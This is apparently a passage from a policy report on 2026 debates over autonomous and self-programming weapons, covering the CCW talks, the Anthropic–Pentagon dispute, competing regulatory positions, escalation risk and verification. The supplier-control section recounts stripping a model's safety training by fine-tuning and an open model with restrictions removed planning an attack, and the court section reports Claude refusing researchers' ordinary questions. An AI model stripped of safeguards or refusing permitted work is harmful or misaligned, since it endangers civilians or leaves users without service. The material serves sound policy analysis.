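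In 2026, British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that people always choose the targets, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO members were having similar discussions.

The quoted official has a point about military advantage, but Britain's duties under IHL do not depend on whether its enemies comply. Jamming is a better argument for lifting the requirement.

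It is also unclear how much would change. The British policy published in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. An officer who sets a target category and an area could already claim to meet this requirement. The British government doesn't seem to have announced a decision, and in its September statement in Geneva it mentioned neither the debate nor self-modification. It asked for a new mandate that can win broad support, but didn't say whether the result should be legally binding.

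The British public is apparently more concerned. In an October poll that Løvold cites, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. That figure may overstate public concern, because few people would tell a pollster that they oppose such controls, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the poll with the survey company Dynata, campaigns on the issue.

### The states that want a treaty

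Most states would accept a binding instrument, for different reasons. Austria wants legal clarity because otherwise each country will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand argues that common obligations would strengthen compliance with international humanitarian law. The Philippines objects to leaving the matter to the great military powers, since the weapons concern every country.

Several of these states were also unhappy with how the experts' report handled self-modification. Norway said that it omits "human authorisation of material modifications to mission and target parameters". France named the same gap, along with legal reviews of modified systems, and wants experts to keep working on both. Türkiye recorded its reading of paragraph 36(d) a few hours before the final session. Given the objections from Norway and France, the clause on mission parameters either disappeared that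 evening or had already lost the requirement for human authorisation.

The ICRC would go furthest, banning both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The first ban would probably cover a drone that can rewrite its targeting software without limits. The ICRC says that this ban had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

Singapore made the best practical objection to a quick treaty. It also hopes for binding rules, but told the meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and use these weapons. Supporters could reply that states that did not join may still feel pressure to follow its rules.

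### From the experts' report to the November mandate

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its non-binding report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains a working description of lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, and calls for control and human judgement in their use.

The description covers tactical target decisions. The Chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets, such as launchers in a valley, and it determines which of them to attack. A weapon that attacks a particular formation that personnel have identified, such as a tank column, apparently doesn't count. The Chair's explanation doesn't separately address a weapon that adds a new category of targets.

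On 29 October, 163 states voted in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. A vote for "an instrument" was not necessarily a vote for a legally binding treaty.

Fewer states are counted as supporting a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the number at 130 worldwide. The same campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 midway through the November conference. The two figures needn't conflict, because only 128 states are parties to the CCW and some of the 130 are not.

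The states considered two proposals. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

The CCW Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November, agreed to work toward an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". Anews reports that the experts may recommend a binding protocol. The parties would still have to accept it by consensus.

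Reports differ on who did most to weaken the mandate. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that Russian procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, also describes Russia as the more active obstructor. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed approach. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relies on the Associated Press, reports that campaigners blamed major military powers including Russia and the United States. Russia seems to have disrupted the talks more than the other two countries did. But the United States or Israel could also have blocked a treaty mandate, so the outcome would probably have been much the same without Russia's obstruction.

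Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate. Both descriptions are fair, because CCW states have agreed for the first time to work on an instrument on these weapons, but the process allows two more years of delay and any state can veto the instrument.

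The new talks might make more progress on self-modification than the old ones did, since France, Norway and the United States all want more work on at least part of the issue.

States that lose patience could try Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots explains that it allows a majority of the parties, currently 65, to have a conference convened to negotiate a protocol. Two-thirds of the campaign's 98 states would be enough. But under Article 8, such a conference adopts protocols in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so opponents who attended could try to claim a veto there too.

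### The REAIM summit

A series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produces political declarations outside the UN. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to Reuters, 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign it.

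The declaration affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments and rigorous testing. Although it has no legal force, fewer countries signed it than the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, which about 60 countries endorsed, including the United States. China last signed such a document in The Hague in 2023.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister at the time, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their opponents remain free. The comparison explains why a government might avoid a binding limit, but it explains less well why one would refuse to sign a non-binding promise to test its weapons.

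### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also set limits in the terms on which they sell their models. In 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms had included both restrictions throughout. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not at first regard the restrictions as a security risk. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

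That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that it was contradictory to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

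Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. In his public statement of 26 February, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. Anthropic's restriction on such weapons was therefore a judgement about current models, and the company could drop it if later models became reliable enough.

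The government's main argument is that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, then leading the Justice Department, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This is a persuasive reason to buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch, but it is a weaker reason to penalise the seller.

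On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which ruled in opposite ways.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

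The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive under this second law, and that a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation was enough. The majority relied partly on the experience of an agency whose researchers found that Claude refused to answer their questions. The Californian order describes what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with a commercial version of Claude that Anthropic worked promptly to fix. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent.

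Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that companies will avoid safeguards if any that the department dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The second designation stands unless the full court intervenes.

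Neither case decided whether a fully autonomous weapon would be lawful, or whether Claude is good enough to run one. Anthropic's two restrictions, as the Californian order describes them, don't mention self-programming. An army might use Claude to write a new recognition routine that an engineer then installs on an autonomous drone. The exact wording of the contract would determine whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare.

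### Other suppliers' terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. The contract language it published allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

That condition makes the limit much weaker than Anthropic's. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement rather than human control over each attack, and the department can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI put more weight on a technical limit, providing its models only through the cloud and not on the weapons themselves. This would stop a jammed drone from using them in flight, but a model in a data centre could still plan an attack and send instructions to drones that have a link, which is roughly how Scout AI's Fury works.

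Axios reported in February 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. A year earlier, Google had removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Meta has allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models since 2024, although the models' general licence terms prohibited military use. These decisions concern military use in general, and none sets a rule for weapons that reprogram themselves.

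### What a supplier controls after delivery

The Californian order describes with unusual precision what a supplier can still do once the military has its model. The table covers Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users.

| Means of control | Effect after delivery |
|---|---|
| Training that shapes how the model behaves | Remains in the model |
| Software that detects harmful use | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
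| Terms of use | Bind the customer by contract, but Anthropic can't enforce them technically |
| Direct view of how the customer uses the model | None |

Suppliers might also control a model through updates. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit still found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory update it. But the White House's June 2026 rule against unapproved changes should stop a supplier from using an update to impose its terms on a customer.

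That leaves training as the only safeguard built into the model itself, and customers can easily weaken it if they can change the model's parameters. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that further training on harmless examples could unintentionally weaken the safeguards somewhat.

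OpenAI hosted that model, so it could have refused to train it. The supplier of an open-weight model can't refuse, because anyone can download the model's parameters. According to Wired, the large model in Scout AI's system was an open one with its restrictions removed. Its original developer may not know that the model was used to plan an attack on a truck.

The result from harmless examples is the more worrying one for a self-programming weapon. A supplier might train a model to refuse to add new categories to a target list. If the drones then retrain that model on pictures of camouflage nets, the refusal might weaken even though nobody in the army or at the supplier decided to remove it. Testing the model again could reveal this, but the supplier has no access to the drones. It could require by contract that the parameters stay fixed, but it would have to trust the army to comply.

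A supplier has the most control before delivery, when it can still refuse to sell. But Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns.

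## Ban, specific limits or existing law, and how a rule could be checked

If one supplier refuses to sell, an army can usually find another, so a dependable limit on self-programming weapons would have to come from states. The mandate states agreed in Geneva in November 2026 leaves open what that limit would be. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a draft from around 2 a.m. still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but those words were gone by 3:30 a.m.

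Campaigners want to ban weapons that target people or that nobody can properly control. The ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and strictly limit the rest. Some military lawyers and former officials think existing law is enough if armies review and test their weapons well. These positions overlap, and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that a "ban or bust" debate can hide points on which states already agree.

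### The case for a ban

Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* calls for a ban only on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that don't allow meaningful human control. The twenty drones clearly belong to the second group, because its examples include systems whose mission parameters, such as the type of target, could change during an operation without human approval.

The argument against weapons that target people is mainly moral:

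1. Before anyone deliberately kills a person, a human being should judge that killing this person is justified.
2. An autonomous weapon makes no such judgement. It compares sensor readings with a stored profile.
3. The user doesn't make it either, because the user does not know whom the weapon will attack.
4. The weapon therefore kills people without anyone having considered them as individuals, which treats them as objects.
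5. This is wrong even if the victims are lawful targets, so better sensors would not solve the problem.

The profile might consist of weight, heat, shape or movement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022). In a 2012 article, the philosopher Peter Asaro put the argument in legal terms, holding that a killing is arbitrary unless someone able to weigh the reasons has decided on it, much as a verdict needs a judge as well as a correct result. Asaro belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that helped found Stop Killer Robots. In May 2025, he told a UN meeting that ethics had not been the main subject of the Geneva talks for many years.

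The moral argument for a complete ban seems to support strict limits on time and area at least as well. Artillery crews don't judge individuals either. They fire at a trench and kill whoever is in it. A defender of the ban can reply that the crew at least judged that trench at that moment, whereas an autonomous drone may find its victim an hour later and somewhere else. This reply is convincing for a drone that searches a whole valley, but much less so for one that searches a single trench for two minutes.

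The campaign would not necessarily ban weapons that target vehicles, although a weapon that destroys a tank also kills its crew. The distinction between targeting people and targeting vehicles looks morally arbitrary, but it is practical. Engineers can check whether "person" is on a target list, and most states already accept a similar distinction for mines, since the 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

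Human Rights Watch (2020) also argues that people are better than machines at reading body language, gestures and tone of voice, which can be necessary for telling fighters from civilians because fighters often wear civilian clothes. This is plausible at a checkpoint, but an autonomous drone should be compared with a drone pilot, who watches shaky video shot from 300 metres up and can't hear anyone's tone of voice. Unlike the moral argument, this one could also become outdated as models improve.

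Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned that small drones able to find people by themselves could be used as weapons of mass destruction. Remotely piloted drones each need a pilot, so killing 10,000 people with them takes a large organisation. A few people could launch 10,000 autonomous drones at once, and the drones would be cheap enough to spread to militias and terrorists.

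A ban would make it harder for terrorists to buy such drones, even though they would ignore it, because no arms company could legally produce them by the million. The ban on chemical weapons has had roughly this effect. A ban on drones would work less well, because the aircraft, the computers and the recognition software all have civilian uses. Russell's scenario does not require drones that program themselves, since a fixed model that recognises people would be enough.

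In September 2026, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the experts' draft even though it did not ban weapons that target people, and said that such a ban could wait for the negotiations. States have not agreed to hold those negotiations. After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, warned that the delay puts civilians at risk.

### Banning the unpredictable and limiting the rest

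The ICRC starts from the duties of the commander. Its argument, set out in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* of December 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. The law requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful.
2. An autonomous weapon attacks without further human involvement, so its user must make these judgements before activating it.
3. The user must therefore consider every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its use.
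4. This is possible only if the user can predict how the weapon will behave and if the situations it might meet are limited.
5. States should therefore ban weapons that nobody can predict, and limit where, when and against what armies may use the others.

Under the ICRC's proposal, the permitted weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and only where there are no civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target only during the journey, but a weapon that identified it as a target in the morning could still strike it in the evening. The same reasoning rules out "trucks carrying missiles" as a target category if the army has borrowed the trucks from a haulage company, even if the commander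 put that category on the list herself.

The ICRC also wants to ban weapons that target people, partly because police forces might start using them. Its proposed wording is almost the same as the mine ban treaty's and covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person.

It is not entirely clear whether the ICRC would ban all learning in use. In the main text of its 2025 paper, the ICRC concludes that weapons whose functioning changes unforeseeably after an attack begins are "likely" indiscriminate by nature, but in the summary it writes "potentially". It also gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as an example of unpredictable weapons. Read literally, that would include a drone with a fixed recognition model, because developers made the model by machine learning. But the ICRC also requires a new legal review when learning changes how a weapon selects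 targets, which would be pointless if the law already prohibited all such weapons. The most sensible reading is that the ICRC would ban learning that changes target selection during an attack, but not a flight controller that adjusts to a chipped propeller. It would help to include this distinction in the treaty text.

Commanders already work with probabilities when they use artillery, since nobody knows exactly where a shell will land. A supporter of learning weapons could cite this in their defence, but artillery crews have fired thousands of shells of the same kind, and a routine that a drone wrote an hour ago has no such record. In its discussion of swarms, the ICRC makes a broader argument, that it is hard to accept that a commander could anticipate a weapon's effects from probability distributions alone. That goes too far as a general rule, because artillery tables are probability distributions.

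Armies may also find the limits too strict, because few places near the Ukrainian front are certain to be empty of civilians. The ICRC answers that most autonomous weapons in service already operate under similar conditions, since they defend ships or bases against missiles under human supervision. This is true of older systems but not of the V2U, so the limits would now require armies to give up some uses of autonomous weapons.

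The ICRC's best historical example is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used such lasers in battle. The comparison is poor for autonomous weapons in general, which several armies have had for decades, but much better for self-programming weapons. As far as anyone knows, no army has fielded a weapon that rewrites its own targeting software, so a ban would not require any army to give one up.

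The ICRC has not changed its position since the November conference. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and, according to A News, repeated its call for both bans. It does not want a ban on all autonomous weapons. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes that the ICRC's joint appeal with the United Nations in August did not call for one.

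A 2020 report by the Swedish institute SIPRI and the ICRC reached similar conclusions. It recommends combining limits on the weapon, limits on the environment in which an army uses it, and human supervision, on the grounds that none of these is enough alone.

### Relying on existing law

Michael Schmitt, an American law professor and former air force lawyer, made the best-known case against a ban in 2013, in a reply to Human Rights Watch:

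1. Existing law already prohibits weapons that nobody can aim and attacks that are indiscriminate or disproportionate.
2. Whether an attack breaks these rules depends on the circumstances. Even a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful in a desert or on the high seas, if no civilians are there.
3. A ban would forbid these lawful uses too.
4. Some future autonomous weapons might spare more civilians than the weapons they replace.
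5. States should therefore rely on legal reviews, testing and training, and punish unlawful attacks.

The humanitarian premise has some support. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes software that pauses an attack when it detects passing civilians or the symbols on a hospital. But this function doesn't require a drone that can reprogram itself, and such a drone might remove it.

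Michael Horowitz, who helped to revise Directive 3000.09 while at the Pentagon, says that commanders have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons. A drone that might attack its own side or miss the enemy is of little use to them. This guards against some faults, but it is a weaker safeguard when the victims are civilians in enemy territory, because the commander may never hear about them. An army that is losing may also accept risks it would normally refuse.

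The ICRC objects that states disagree about what existing law requires. They did so at the Geneva talks, where governments that all accept IHL could not agree on whether a weapon may change its own mission parameters. Schmitt's approach also depends heavily on the legal review, and a self-programming weapon can change after the review. He could answer that a drone confined to an empty desert harms no civilians however badly it reprograms itself. That is true while it stays there, but then the limit on where it operates is what protects civilians, and the ICRC wants to make such limits compulsory.

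The table shows how the positions would probably apply to five weapons.

| Weapon | Stop Killer Robots | ICRC | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy with a fixed library of military radars | Allowed under human control | Allowed within limits | Allowed if the review finds it lawful |
| Drone with a fixed model that attacks soldiers | Banned | Banned | Allowed where it can meet the rules on attacks |
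| Drone that learns in flight to recognise disguised launchers | Banned if the learning changes its mission parameters | Probably banned | Depends on whether the review covered the learning |
| Drone that adds trucks to its own target list | Banned | Almost certainly banned | Hard to approve, but not expressly banned |
| Tank-hunting drone whose flight controller adjusts to damage | Allowed under human control | Allowed within limits | Allowed if the review finds it lawful |

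People disagree most about drones that attack soldiers, and these drones need not program themselves. Even the view that existing law is enough offers little support for a drone that edits its own target list, because it is hard to see what a reviewer could approve.

### How much an army gains from self-modification

The military argument for self-programming weapons is that enemies jam communications and keep adapting. A drone cut off from headquarters can't receive new instructions, and its recognition model may stop working within a month if the enemy adopts new disguises.

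Jamming alone is a reason to put software on the drone, but not to let that software change itself. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, report that Ukraine has fitted tens of thousands of drones with computer modules for target lock, which doesn't require the software to learn during flight.

Adaptation is the better argument, because countermeasures can appear quickly. Daniel Patt, a defence researcher, told the US Congress that about 70% of the GPS-guided Excalibur shells fired in Ukraine hit their targets at first, but Russian jamming cut that to 6% six weeks later. He estimated that a new weapon in this war stays at peak effectiveness for about two weeks.

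People can also respond quickly. When Russia jammed the Starlink satellite network in 2022, its owner, SpaceX, restored service by the next day with a software change, according to Dave Tremper, then the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare. This is only one case, and a connection is easier to fix than target recognition because engineers can see at once whether it works again. They need new pictures and tests on civilian vehicles before they can trust a new recognition model.

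Suppose the enemy changes its disguises every *c* days and engineers need *u* days to notice the change, then retrain, test and release the model. The drones then have an up-to-date model for about 1 − *u*/*c* of the time, as long as *u* is smaller than *c*.

| Enemy changes its disguises every | Update takes 1 day | Update takes 3 days | Update takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 79% | 50% |
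| 7 days | 86% | 57% | 0% |
| 2 days | 50% | 0% | 0% |

If disguises change every two weeks, the pace Patt gives, an army that updates its drones within a day gets most of the benefit while people still approve every version. An army that takes a week loses half the benefit, but it would probably gain more from hiring engineers and automating tests than from removing human approval. A self-programming drone wouldn't get the full benefit either, because it also needs time to notice the new disguise and collect examples of it.

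Most attack drones in Ukraine also fly for minutes or a few hours and destroy themselves on impact. Whatever such a drone learns in flight is lost unless the drone can transmit it, and if it can reach headquarters, people can check the new software before the next launch. Self-modification would bring an advantage that approved updates could not only when a group of drones on a long mission can communicate with each other but not with headquarters, as was the case with the twenty drones.

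The enemy could also influence what those drones learned. Wilson and Donnelly describe patterned patches that can hide a tank from a recognition model or make it look like a civilian vehicle. A patch can fool a fixed model until the next update. If a model learns from what it sees, the enemy can also stage scenes to mislead it. If the enemy knew that the drones had learned to look for steel legs and a warm rear, it could put heaters in wooden decoys. Worse, it could fire a missile from beside a row of tractors, and the drones might learn to identify tractors as missile launchers.

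There is a case for letting drones modify their own software, but only in limited circumstances. It is strongest for long missions under jamming, when nobody can correct a drone's mistakes.

### Could opposing drones start a "flash war"?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the work on the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, worries about what happens when autonomous weapons on both sides react to each other. His argument, most fully developed in his 2018 book *Army of None*, has these steps:

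1. Autonomous systems can respond to each other faster than people can follow.
2. Each army keeps its software secret, so neither can test how its own system will react to the other's.
3. Some combinations will therefore behave in ways that neither side intended.
4. In war, nobody stands above both sides with the power to stop them.
5. A minor clash could therefore grow into a major one before people intervene.

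Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, American share prices collapsed within minutes as trading programs reacted to each other, then recovered most of their losses almost as quickly. An automatic five-second pause in one important market helped end the fall. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

A 2012 case is closer to the subject of software updates. Knight Capital, a trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers and forgot the eighth, where old code began to send unintended orders. Staff noticed a problem but couldn't find the cause, and they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, even though people had approved the update and were in the room the whole time.

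The comparison with markets understates the danger in that an exchange can pause trading and cancel trades, but no one can cancel an attack that has killed somebody. It also exaggerates the danger, because drones are slower than trades and limited in number. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 12 minutes to reach a target 20 km away, and each side can launch only the drones that people have built and prepared. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in that time at almost no cost.

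Suppose each attack provokes *r* further attacks from the other side on average. If *r* is below 1, the exchange dies out after about 1/(1 − *r*) attacks, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the fighting grows until someone stops it or the drones run out. With *r* at 1.5 and 12 minutes between rounds, a single attack becomes about 21 within an hour. An officer could make a phone call in that time, but two governments might not be able to find out what happened.

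Self-modification can change *r*. Suppose a system learns that enemy guns usually open fire shortly after their radar switches on, and starts attacking as soon as it detects the radar. If that raises *r* from 0.9 to 1.1, a clash that would have ended after about ten attacks no longer ends by itself. The army could not have found this in a test, because its software did not yet behave that way and it did not have the enemy's software.

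The evidence for a flash war is thin, and no such war has happened. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation, but this was one game with human players. Mishra and colleagues also expect opportunities for unintended escalation, though only in general terms. Scharre's argument shows that tests by one army alone can't rule out a flash war, even though it doesn't show that one is likely. This is another reason to cap the number of attacks, since a cap of ten on each side would stop the exchange at twenty.

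### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't tell from those images what software a drone carries. Two drones from the same production line may look identical even if one runs a fixed model and the other can rewrite its target list. The difference may be a single setting, so an army could show inspectors a drone with that ability locked and unlock it the next day.

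Inspectors with full access could still check whether the drone carries a code-writing model, which files that model can edit, and whether a separate computer holds the mission limits. But the army would have to reveal what its drones look for and what they overlook. An enemy with a copy of the recognition model could test disguises on it until one worked. Few governments would accept such inspections by a rival in peacetime, and probably none would during a war.

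A drone could instead prove which software it is running without revealing the software. The method uses the same digital fingerprints that let a drone refuse unapproved code:

1. The state gives a neutral body the fingerprint of every approved version, but keeps the software itself secret.
2. An inspector chooses a drone and sends it a random number.
3. A protected chip in the drone calculates the fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it together with the number.
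4. The inspector checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on the list.

The random number stops the drone from replaying an old answer. If the drone had rewritten its recognition routine, the fingerprint would match no approved version. The state would reveal little except how often it updates its drones.

However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the software has not changed yet. The approved version might contain a function for rewriting itself after take-off, and the inspector could not tell without reading the code. The fingerprint also would not show that a person approved the version, since a program could send new fingerprints to the neutral body automatically. The state might also have built the chip to report a false fingerprint, or hidden a second computer in the drone.

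Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a related method for ICRAC in 2013. An army would record the data from each attack and deposit only a digital fingerprint of the record. If someone later alleged a violation, the army would have to produce the record, and the fingerprint would show whether it had been altered. This protects secrets well because most records would never leave the army. The method can't help if the drone was out of contact and its record was lost with it.

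States could also share incident reports. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, and their navies met every year to discuss violations. Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2021 that states negotiate a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Other armies could learn about a type of fault from these reports before it kills anyone, but states can leave out anything embarrassing and can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

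| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | Whether the software can edit itself or its limits | Whether the army changes it afterwards | High, because it exposes targets and blind spots |
| Proof of loaded software | Whether the drone runs an approved version | What that version does and who approved it | Low, mainly the pace of updates |
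| Shared incident reports | How known failures happened | Failures that the army hides or overlooks | Medium |
| Common test standards | Whether a version copes with known difficult cases | Whether the army fields that version | Low if only a pass or fail is published |
| Voluntary notification | What the state claims about its weapons | Whether the claim is true | Low |

Common test standards would be useful even between enemies, because each side wants the other's drones to avoid ambulances and early-warning radars. Testers would have to keep some test pictures secret so that developers couldn't train their models just to pass the test.

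In wartime, the enemy can sometimes check even voluntary notification, which looks like the weakest measure. Ukrainian specialists discovered without Russian permission that later V2Us had no modem. If a state declared that its drones never change their own software, and investigators then recovered drones from the same batch with different parameters, the state would have to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, such as different software releases, and a drone can encrypt or erase its files. Still, a government has some reason to make truthful declarations if it expects the enemy to recover its drones.

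States have adopted weapons bans without inspections before, with mixed results. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. The ban on blinding lasers has none either, but states have largely kept to it. One likely reason is that armies gain little from blinding soldiers they can defeat in other ways.

A ban on weapons that rewrite their own targeting software could be closer to the laser ban in this respect, because an army could get most of the same benefit from updates that people approve within a day. A ban on all drones that choose their own targets would be much harder to sustain without inspections, because a cheating army's drones would keep working under heavy jamming while its opponent's would not.
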